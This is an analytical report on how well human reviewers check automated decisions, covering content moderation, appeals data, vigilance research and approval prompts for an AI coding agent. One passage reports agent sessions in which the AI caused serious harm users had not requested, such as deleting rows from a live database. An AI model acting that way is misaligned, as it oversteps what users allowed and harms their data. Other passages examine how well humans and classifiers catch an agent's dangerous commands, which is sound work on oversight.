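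Supporters of wider access argue that H should include only the harm that the model adds, because if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, a refusal mostly hurts defenders, who find and repair flaws more slowly. OpenAI makes a similar case for giving verified defenders wide access, with safeguards that become stronger as models become more capable. However, Anthropic (2026) documents misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The total harm a model adds across hundreds of attacks might therefore be large even if it adds little to each one.

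Another argument for making a few refusals impossible to override is that attackers can keep asking until a tired or careless reviewer agrees. For an irreversible harm, they need to succeed only once. A rule without exceptions removes that opportunity, but it also blocks some unusual, legitimate work, such as building a working copy of ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) to test a defence against it. Anthropic's earlier page listed ransomware development among the uses that are almost always malicious and said that its programme would not unblock them.

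Even when the rule has no exceptions, the classifier can be wrong about whether a request falls under it. If it blocks a hospital administrator who asks how to recover from a ransomware attack, the company can correct the mistake without making an exception, because she is not developing ransomware. A reviewer handling her complaint could decide what she had asked for from the text of her request, and would not have to judge whether she was telling the truth about herself.

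## How often people change automated decisions

The override rate is the share of human-reviewed automated decisions that the reviewer changes. It includes both changes that correct mistakes and changes that introduce them, so a published rate for refusals would fill a gap in the data but would not show whether human review improves decisions.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The rate has two parts:

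override rate = (machine error rate × share of errors caught) + (machine accuracy × share of correct decisions wrongly changed)

In an invented example, a classifier makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. Reviewer B catches 10% of the errors and wrongly changes 4.6% of the correct decisions.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
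|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 5 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 19 | 44 |
| Decisions changed (override rate) | 49 (4.9%) | 49 (4.9%) |
| Errors missed | 20 | 45 |
| Errors at the end (final error rate) | 39 (3.9%) | 89 (8.9%) |

A manager could not distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer B by their override rates alone. Reviewer A lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, while Reviewer B raises it to 8.9%, so the platform would make fewer errors by letting the software decide alone than by employing Reviewer B.

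A correct override removes an error and a wrong one adds an error, so a reviewer improves on the software only if more than half of her overrides are right. Reviewer A, who is right in 30 of 49, passes this test, and Reviewer B, who is right in 5 of 49, fails it. The doctors whose overrides of prescribing alerts were appropriate 53% of the time would barely pass. The test assumes that missing a violation is as bad as removing an acceptable post. Where a missed violation is much worse, as with threats of violence, a platform may sensibly keep a reviewer whose removals are mostly unnecessary.

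A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the company improves its classifier, so that the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and Reviewer A works as before. Her override rate falls from 4.9% to 3.2%. It would also fall to 3.2% if the classifier stayed the same and she started catching only 25% of its errors. The final error rate is about 2.8% in the first case and 5.7% in the second.

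In the first case, Reviewer A's final error rate with the better classifier is 2.8%, which is worse than the 2% the software would achieve without her. She still catches 60% of the software's errors, but it now makes so few that she adds more errors than she fixes by wrongly changing 2% of its correct decisions. A reviewer with her habits reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above about 3.2%. A platform that improves its classifier therefore needs its reviewers to make fewer wrong changes, even if they were accurate enough before.

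The same problem affects comparisons between workplaces. Staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode 39% of mandatory labels, and the median Kentucky judge overruled the lenient default about two-thirds of the time. Those rates are far above 4.9%, but they do not show that hotline staff and judges were more careful than Reviewer A. The software may have been wrong more often, or the people using it may have had different goals from its designers.

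### People and bots on Reddit

The Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues used also show how often moderators changed the decisions of bots and of one another. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals, 44% of them made by bots. Most decisions in the logs have no usable reason. The study groups all the actions on one comment into a case, and calls the case disputed if at least two moderators, whether volunteers or bots, acted on it and did not all take the same action.

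Disputed cases contain 578,251 of these actions, or 13.5%. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but the percentage is a share of actions, not cases. A dispute needs at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments were disputed, which is 8%, or roughly one in 13.

In most disputes, a person restored something a bot had removed. A bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and in 93% of those, the person's approval came directly after the bot's removal. The first action in a dispute was a removal 95% of the time when a bot took it, but only 31% of the time when a person did.

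Another figure in the study seems to contradict this. The study reports that 46% of disputed cases involved a bot, but the sequences in which a bot acted first or last already add up to 92%, so the two figures cannot both be shares of cases. The numbers behind the 46% add up to 578,251, which is again the count of actions. Disputes with a bot may therefore make up 92% of cases but contain only 46% of the actions. In that case, disputes among people alone would have averaged at least 27 actions per comment, which is hard to believe.

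The 46% figure is more likely bots' share of the actions in disputes. If every dispute had two actions, the reported sequences would put that share at about 48%, which is close. The study does not confirm this reading. If it is right, bots took part in about nine out of ten disputes, and the study's summary understates their role by putting it at almost half.

By the same arithmetic, people restored a comment directly after at most 235,000 of the bots' 1.9 million logged actions, an override rate of at most about 12%. The rate is probably higher among decisions that a person looked at, because volunteers do not check everything a bot does.

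Alipour and colleagues call this pattern overmoderation by bots, and some of their examples fit that description. In one, AutoModerator removed someone's comment joking about keeping his body fat until spring, because he had called himself a "europoor", a word in the community's racism filter.

But the log makes the bots' mistakes look more one-sided than they were. A bot takes no action when it lets a comment through, so if a volunteer later removes the comment, the log shows no reversal. Some removals were also not really judgements about the comment. According to its notice, one bot filtered every comment by default because its community feared intervention by Reddit's staff. Volunteers who approved comments there were carrying out the next step of a procedure, but their approvals look the same as corrections in the log. Moderators sometimes remove a whole discussion temporarily and then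 reinstate it, which can add more reversals of this kind.

Disputes with bots were generally easier to settle than disputes among people. Alipour and colleagues measured how much a comment's text helped a trained model predict the final decision. It helped most in disputes with a bot, less in cases that people had decided without dispute, and least in disputes among people. The researchers also asked six language models to decide cases. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.59 on disputes with a bot and 0.51 on disputes among people, where a coin toss would score about 0.5. The researchers conclude that better models may not be enough for the hardest cases. They may be right, because a comment's text may not reveal whether its author was trolling. But Llama 70B did poorly even on disputes with a bot, and companies have since released much stronger models.

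When one volunteer reversed another, the one who made the change had usually moderated for longer. Across 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions, the difference averaged 51 days (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues see this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. The difference is small for communities where some moderators joined as early as 2012. Joining dates were available for only about 60% of the human moderators. The study also treats the last action as the right one, so it cannot show that the senior moderator was correct. Newcomers may also leave a senior colleague's decision alone even when they disagree with it.

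### Why half of all appeals can succeed when 5% of decisions are wrong

Reddit's logs include decisions that nobody complained about, whereas many of the figures for large platforms come from appeals. The share of appealed decisions that are reversed can be many times the share of all decisions that are wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 of them wrongly (all numbers are invented). Users appeal 20% of the wrong removals, which is 10,000, and 1% of the correct ones, which is 9,500. If reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 10,000 of the 19,500 appealed removals, or 51%. Only 5% of all the removals were wrong, but someone who sees the 51% figure might think about half were. The other 40,000 wrong removals stand because nobody appealed them.

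The general relationship has the same form as the calculation for verified users of AI models:

odds that an appealed removal is wrong = odds that any removal is wrong × (share of wrong removals appealed / share of correct removals appealed)

In the example, the odds that a removal is wrong are 1 to 19. Authors are 20 times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one, so the odds that an appealed removal is wrong are 20 to 19, or a 51% chance.

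Outsiders rarely know that factor of 20, and the platform can change it without changing the classifier. If a one-click form leads users to appeal 5% of correct removals instead of 1%, the reversal rate drops from 51% to 17%. The platform could announce this drop as an improvement even though the classifier's error rate had not changed.

### YouTube in 2020

A sudden change within one company gives a better comparison. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its moderators from working, YouTube began to rely more on software. From April to June it removed around 11 million videos, about double the usual number. Users appealed around 320,000 of these removals, and YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, roughly double the usual proportion, according to The Verge's *YouTube brings back more human moderators after AI systems over-censor*, which cites *Financial Times* reporting.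 If users appealed the usual share of removals, the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled, because there were twice as many appeals and each was twice as likely to succeed.

The reinstated videos were about 1.5% of all removals. That is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the error rate, since nobody appealed 97% of removals and some of those were surely wrong too. The comparison with earlier months is more informative because the main difference was that software made more of the first decisions, although the pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded and how much time they had to complain.

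YouTube knowingly accepted these mistakes. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing somewhat more videos. He also pointed out that YouTube removed more than half of the 11 million videos before any user had watched them, and over 80% before they had ten views. Human reviewers would find it hard to work that fast, but the speed doesn't help people whose harmless videos are removed. YouTube later brought back more human moderators.

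### What platforms report in Europe

Platforms' transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act now follow a common template. The European Commission says this makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare, because companies may still check their decisions in different ways.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them, or about 98 million, without human review, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026). The trade publication Global Dating Insights gives a similar share, 93.8%, for the second half of 2025, and adds that later checks found 97.6% of the automated decisions correct. If the remaining 2.4% were all mistakes and the rate stayed the same in 2026, TikTok's software wrongly removed more than 2.3 million uploads in six months. The company had 3,738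 moderators for the EU in that period, 41% fewer than in October 2024.

The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on what TikTok counts as a check. Having careful reviewers examine a random sample would produce a fair estimate, but counting every removal as correct unless an appeal reversed it would produce a much higher one. In the invented example, appeals reversed 10,000 of 1,000,000 removals, so the platform could claim 99% accuracy when only 95% of its removals were correct.

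Across all platforms, the European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the companies' own complaint systems since the law began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. So many reversals suggest that appeals are worth having. The error rate among all moderation decisions may differ from 30%, because people may be more likely to appeal wrong decisions than correct ones. A 30% reversal rate would imply an error rate of about 2% if people were 20 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a correct one, and about 18% if they were twice as likely.

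TikTok's 2.4% and the Commission's 30% could therefore both be accurate. The two figures would be consistent if TikTok were typical and people appealed wrong decisions about 17 times as often as correct ones. But this report has no independent measure of that ratio, and the figures cover different companies and periods. Humans did not make all of the 50 million reversals, because platforms let software decide some appeals, as Meta did with the video from Al-Shifa Hospital.

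### Disputes outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body independent of the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them, as Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, details its process and results in its *Transparency Report* (2026). When a dispute falls within its scope, the Centre asks the platform for the content, and its reviewers judge whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the case. The decisions are not binding and took an average of 65 days.

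From April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre made 10,285 decisions. It overturned the platform's decision after a review in 1,714 cases, upheld it in 1,193, and decided the other 7,378 by default. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Counting default decisions as overturned raises the rate to 88%, but most of that figure reflects platforms' failure to send content rather than mistakes in their moderation.

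The Centre's next report covers October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlaps with the earlier one by six months. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* gives its main figures. The Centre issued more than 16,800 decisions. It was able to review the content in nearly 5,000 cases, fewer than three in ten, and disagreed with the platform in 74% of those. Another 10,000 were default decisions for the user. It decided a further 1,950 for the platform on procedural grounds, because the cases fell outside the relevant article of the law.

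The share of decisions that the Centre overturned rose from 59% to 74% partly because the mix of cases changed, so the increase does not necessarily mean that platforms became worse at moderation. In the earlier period, the Centre reviewed 45 cases in which a platform had left up suspected fraud. The later report has about 1,000 such cases, and in 86% of them the content broke the platform's rules. Without the fraud cases, the Centre would have overturned about 71% of decisions, so fraud accounts for only about three of the 15 percentage points. Other changes in who complained, and about what, may explain some of the rest.

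The overall rate also combines different kinds of mistake. In the earlier period, the Centre overturned 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up, 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove it, and 35% of fewer than 150 account suspensions. Almost three-quarters of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had done too little. About half of all reviewed cases (1,433) concerned hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Both individuals and organisations bring such cases, and a group that monitors hate speech has reason to pick clear violations, which would raise the rate.

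Suspensions were the most common type of dispute, with more than 5,000 eligible cases, but platforms rarely supplied the post that had led to the ban. Sometimes they said they could not find it, or they sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. The 35% therefore comes from a tiny, non-random part of the cases. If platforms more readily produce the evidence when it supports them, the true share of wrongful suspensions among these disputes is higher.

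The Journal also reports rates for each company in the later period: 93% of YouTube's decisions were overturned, 77% of TikTok's, 75% of Instagram's and 67% of Facebook's. The Centre asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The Centre can still review a post that a platform has left up, because the user supplies a link, but it can't see a video that YouTube has deleted. Nearly all the decisions behind the 93% figure were therefore probably about videos that YouTube left up after someone reported them. That figure can't be compared with the 50% from 2020, which concerned videos that YouTube had removed.

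The Centre reviews decisions made by both software and people, so none of its rates shows how often people override software. The table gives the denominator of each percentage in this part and the previous two.

| Source and period | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the EU, January–June 2026 (Shopifreaks) | About 104 million removed uploads | 94.1% removed without human review |
| TikTok, July–December 2025 (Global Dating Insights) | Automated decisions that TikTok later checked | 97.6% confirmed correct |
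| All platforms in the EU, since the law applied (European Commission) | 165 million decisions that users appealed to the platform | 30% reversed |
| Out-of-court bodies, January–June 2025 (Stieffatre) | More than 1,800 disputes | 52% overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 reviewed cases (7,378 default decisions left out) | 59% overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025–September 2026 (The Journal) | Nearly 5,000 reviewed cases (about 12,000 procedural decisions left out) | 74% overturned |
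| YouTube, April–June 2020 (The Verge) | About 320,000 appealed removals | Half reinstated |

### Approving what an AI agent does

Users of Claude Code who approve its actions one by one can stop a mistake before it happens instead of appealing afterward. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 3% of these permission prompts, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task.

Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but a high approval rate does not prove it. If 3% of the proposed commands were bad, a user who read every one carefully would reject 3%, the same share as a user who read nothing and rejected 3% at random. Most commands in a coding session are routine, such as running a test or listing files, and users have little reason to refuse them.

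The 39% is no better as evidence of careful review. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another method, left something out of her request, or has changed her mind. Changing course at that stage also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started, and a hasty user could reject a plan after reading its first line. The gap between 3% and 39% does show that the same product can draw very different responses from its users. It fits the idea that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, but it would also appear if plans gave people more to disagree with.

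The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People who have silenced routine prompts should see a riskier mix of prompts, which would call for more rejections. But the users who trust the agent most are no longer in the sample, so the approval rate excludes every dangerous command they let through.

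Anthropic reported in an earlier account of auto mode that users accept 93% of prompts. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate has fallen from 7% to 3%. As with Reviewer A, the rate could have fallen because the software improved, since a more capable agent proposes fewer bad commands, or because people stopped reading the prompts.

Comparing outcomes is more informative than counting approvals. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates do not show how common such harm is across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier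 work.

Measuring the share of errors that people catch requires knowing which commands are dangerous. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the research firm replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous in ordinary use and users caught the same share, only about one rejection in 20 would stop a dangerous command. The rest would stop harmless commands, which users can sometimes have good reasons to refuse. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is much stronger evidence of poor review than an approval rate of 97%.

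## Whether review gets worse over time

On average, the testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% for those who met it early in a session and about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This drop could have several causes, of which tiredness is the most obvious, and rest would fix only some of them.

### Five causes that look alike

Research on the subject began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and their performance fell after half an hour (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's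 half-hour limit on monitoring is based on it.

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. It depends more on repetition than on hours worked, so it can develop over weeks of short sessions. When what people are looking for is rare, they tend to search for less time and want stronger evidence before they act. General tiredness comes from long hours and lack of sleep, and it affects unfamiliar work as well as routine work. Distress comes from the material and could make a moderator stricter, because she wants the post gone, or more lenient, because she has seen worse.

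| Cause | Expected pattern | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Decline within the first hour of continuous watching | A short break restores performance |
| Habituation | Decline with each similar prompt, continuing from day to day | A prompt that looks different restores attention |
| Rarity | Many misses whenever violations are scarce, even early in a shift | Performance improves when violations become more common |
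| General tiredness | Decline over a long day or after poor sleep | Performance on an unfamiliar task falls too |
| Distress | Change that builds with exposure to harmful posts and may outlast days off | Reviewers of violent posts change more than reviewers of spam |

On an ordinary shift, hours, cases and exposure all increase together, so a plot of accuracy against time can't separate their effects. A platform could separate some of them by varying the pace. One group could read 200 posts in two hours and another could read 200 in four. Accuracy should then fall by a similar amount in both groups if the cause is habituation, but by more in the slower group if the cause is tiredness. The platform would also have to randomize the order of the queue, because otherwise the later posts might be harder.

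### Less able, or more reluctant?

A reviewer who catches fewer violations late in the day may have become worse at telling violations from harmless posts. She may also see the difference as well as before but want more evidence before she acts. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(share of violations caught) − z(share of harmless posts wrongly flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of violations caught) + z(share of harmless posts wrongly flagged)]

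Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A reviewer with a higher d′ is better at telling the two kinds of post apart, and one with a higher c is more reluctant to flag anything. In the following invented example, a reviewer reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 are violations.

| Reviewer's state | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | d′ | c | Total mistakes |
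|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 110 |
| Later, less able | 65% | 15% | 1.42 | 0.33 | 170 |
| Later, more reluctant | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 | About 80 |

Both reviewers miss more violations later than they did at the start. But the reluctant one makes fewer mistakes in total, because she wrongly flags about 40 fewer harmless posts. Whether her change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to wrongly remove a joke. In a study that counted only missed violations, both reviewers would appear to have gotten worse.

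### The 1,053 testers

The testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through the session, each tester met a dangerous command. This was a seeded test item, a case with a known right answer placed among the ordinary ones. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
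|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 937 of the commands (89%), and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. That 5% represents only six refusals, and a careful reviewer with more at stake might have caught more.

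The comparison between early and late prompts is weaker than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared testers who saw it early with others who saw it late, and did not observe any individual getting worse. Anthropic has not said whether it chose the timing at random. Even if it did, only people whose sessions contained many prompts could be in the late group, and people who approve prompts without reading them may get through more of them. The 5% could therefore partly reflect hastier testers in the late group.

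The company has also not published the size of each group. If every tester was in either the 17% group or the 5% group, an overall rate of 13.6% would mean that the late group had about 300 people, 15 of whom refused the command. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If there was also a middle group, the late group could be much smaller and its rate less certain.

The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session had lasted, so the late commands were probably not much harder to recognise. This supports a real decline in the testers' performance, but the experiment can't identify the cause. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen many similar prompts, had probably found all of them harmless and had been working for some time, so habituation, rarity and tiredness all predict the decline. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts testers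 refused, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell whether testers became less able to recognise harmful commands or more reluctant to refuse prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so an independent repetition with working developers would be valuable. The decline matters less than the low starting rate, because most of the failure was present before the testers had much time to tire. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved more than 870.

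### Three weeks of the same warning

Following the same people over several weeks gives better evidence of habituation. In a field experiment for *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to download and rank three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The researchers had secretly built the app store, which showed the permissions each app requested. Students first passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as permission to charge purchases to their credit card.

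The 102 students who completed at least seven of the 15 days saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. They refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions at the start and 64% by the end. The final rate was 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Habituation seems to explain this decline better than long hours or the rarity of forbidden permissions. The task involved only a handful of warnings a day, and more than a third of all the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The difference between the two groups also points to habituation, since tiredness would not depend on what the warning looked like. A day or more without warnings also made the odds of a refusal about 2.2 times as high, although this estimate is imprecise.

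Some of the decline may have been due to learning. The instructions said that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose their course credit. If a student accepted one and nothing happened, she had some reason to take the next warning less seriously. The same could happen to a reviewer who never hears about her mistakes. Another 32 students dropped out within the first week, and it is unclear whether they would have paid more or less attention than those who stayed.

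A second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured attention directly. For five days in a row, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at 260 images a day while a camera tracked their eyes. Some warnings appeared four times every day, and each day also included 20 new images of ordinary software. Tiredness should weaken the response to every image, but habituation should weaken it only for the repeated ones, so the new images served as a baseline. The brain's visual areas responded less to the repeated warnings over time, and the average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

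Attention to the warnings recovered only partly overnight. If moderators behave similarly, a reviewer might start Friday less attentive than she started Monday, even after sleeping well. But the scanner study was small and showed each warning far more often than people would normally see it. Posts also vary more than warnings do. The recommended label is the part of a moderator's screen most like a security warning, since it appears in the same place with the same wording on every case.

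### Reminders that doctors see again and again

Medical software shows clinicians thousands of prompts a year, so researchers can use it to study habituation in daily work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccination or a cancer test. A typical clinician accepted around a fifth of the reminders they received.

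Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. The likelihood fell by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference. This counts against general tiredness as the main cause, although annual totals are a poor measure of how tired someone was at the end of a long day.

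These results compare clinicians with one another and do not follow individual clinicians as reminders accumulate. Low acceptance could also cause repeat reminders rather than result from them, because a reminder that a doctor ignores may come back at the next visit. Dismissing a repeat can be sensible too, for example when a patient refused the same vaccine three months earlier for a reason that hasn't changed.

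The more direct test, by Ancker and colleagues, found no decline in monthly acceptance of six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians. If the clinicians had become habituated, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are a small sample. The two kinds of prompt also require different things of doctors, so habituation may depend heavily on how useful the prompt is.

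People can also ignore a prompt without being worn out by it. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A moderator who no longer reads a bad classifier's suggestions might likewise feel fine and decide well, as long as she still examines the posts.

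### Mammograms, where false alarms fell

Reading mammograms is more like moderation than watching radar is. An expert works through a long series of images, takes as long as she needs on each and decides whether to act. Evidence is divided on whether she gets worse over time, and the best-known decline was found in an old test.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) propose FALCON, a system that accounts for a person's fatigue when dividing cases between that person and software. To check their simulated reviewers against real behaviour, they use a curve in which radiologists' correct recalls (decisions to call a woman back for further tests) fall from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They credit the curve to Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), which analysed radiologists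 reading a set of films for an assessment scheme. That study found no significant effect of the time of day, but performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes.

Radiologists may behave differently when no patient depends on the answer. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six further experiments, but each had only 8 to 22 participants, and an unusually high share of the images were abnormal. The 2024 study instead used the records of England's breast screening programme, covering more than a million women and 360 experts. A computer logged the time of every decision, and the researchers counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break.

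Over as many as 200 women in a row, the experts showed no statistically significant fall in the number of cancers they found. They did become faster and recalled fewer women:

| Position since last break | Average time per woman | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th woman | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th woman | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts recalled more women again, which partly reversed the drop.

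Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the women later in each batch looked healthier. In half of the trial that supplied the data, the two experts who read each batch went through it in opposite orders, and the recall rate fell for both. It also fell when the researchers compared sessions of the same length, so the decline was not caused by faster experts choosing longer sessions. The comparison of early and late testers in Anthropic's experiment lacks these checks.

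Detection may still have fallen slightly, although the study found no significant fall. It estimates that the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, this compounds to 0.998²⁰, or about 0.96, a 4% reduction. The interval runs from an 11% reduction to a slight increase. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. The two countries' estimates for cancer detection are close, though only the Norwegian one was statistically significant. FALCON's curve falls by 15% in relative terms over 100 readings, which is outside the English confidence interval.

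The experts seem to have become more reluctant rather than less able, because their d′ did not fall but they required more evidence before recalling a woman. The 2014 paper's definition of a vigilance decrement includes either more misses or fewer false alarms, so the English experts had one by that definition even though their overall accuracy improved.

The findings on English mammogram readers do not show that moderators can safely work for two hours without a break. Those experts read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and chose their own pauses. Each image also stayed on the screen until they had decided, unlike a blip on a radar. Moderators can usually keep an item on screen too, but many work to targets. A study of working airport baggage screeners found limited evidence of decline at low and medium workloads, and a clear decline when bags came quickly. Pace and control over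 breaks may therefore matter as much as session length.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that examined it in real work. Two of those four, one on radar and one on baggage, found no decline.

### Parole hearings and the order of cases

The most famous evidence that decisions get worse over time comes from Israeli courts. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that judges tired by repeated decisions preferred to leave prisoners where they were. A tired moderator who confirms whatever the software has done would be making the same kind of choice.

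The order of the cases was not random, however. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

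Scheduling might still explain much of the decline in favorable rulings, since successful requests took longer to decide. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Glöckner showed by simulation that if judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, few of the cases heard at the end of each session will succeed. The success rate could then fall steeply even if the judges never tired.

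Studies in other settings have also found little or no evidence of such fatigue. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a joint experiment by 23 laboratories on the related theory that self-control runs down with use, and the effect was close to zero. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) reports the finding given in its title. These results don't prove that judges or moderators do not tire. But a fall from 65% to nearly zero within a single session is far too large to assume for moderators based on one study whose cases came in a chosen order.

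### Why a falling override rate may be good news

Moderation queues have the same ordering problem, because software often decides which posts come first. If a reviewer starts with the clearest violations, she will agree with most of the recommended removals in her first hour. The later posts are more doubtful, so she should override more of them, and a constant override rate could mean that her attention has declined. If the queue starts with the doubtful posts, her override rate would fall over the day even if she stayed alert.

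Over months, the rate can also fall because the classifier improves (as in the earlier example of Reviewer A), because the cases become easier, or because the reviewer learns to leave correct decisions alone. Each row below gives a different reason why Reviewer A's rate might fall from 4.9% to about 4.0% (all numbers are invented).

| What changed | Software's errors | Share of errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Final error rate |
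|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (override rate 4.9%) | 5.0% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Better classifier or easier cases | 3.4% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| More skilled reviewer | 5.0% | 60% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Less attentive reviewer | 5.0% | 42% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The more skilled reviewer resembles the English mammogram experts, who took fewer unnecessary actions as a session went on. A manager who saw only her override rate might send her for retraining. To distinguish the rows, the platform needs to know how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she overturns. Counting the errors she catches requires cases with known answers. The platform also has to keep the classifier's version and the mix of cases constant, or at least record when they change.

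A rising override rate is no easier to interpret. Over several years, Kentucky judges gradually returned to their old practices and departed from the recommended default more often, probably more because they believed in those practices than because they had become more alert.

### What is known about moderators

In *HateBuffer* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues had 80 people moderate 100 comments on a fictional news site. A control group read the comments as written. Three other groups used versions of a tool that hid the target of the abuse, rewrote offensive phrases in milder words, or did both and let people click to see the original. The researchers found no difference between the groups in fatigue or negative emotion afterwards, though they had expected the milder text to be less tiring. Accuracy was also similar, at 75% to 80%.

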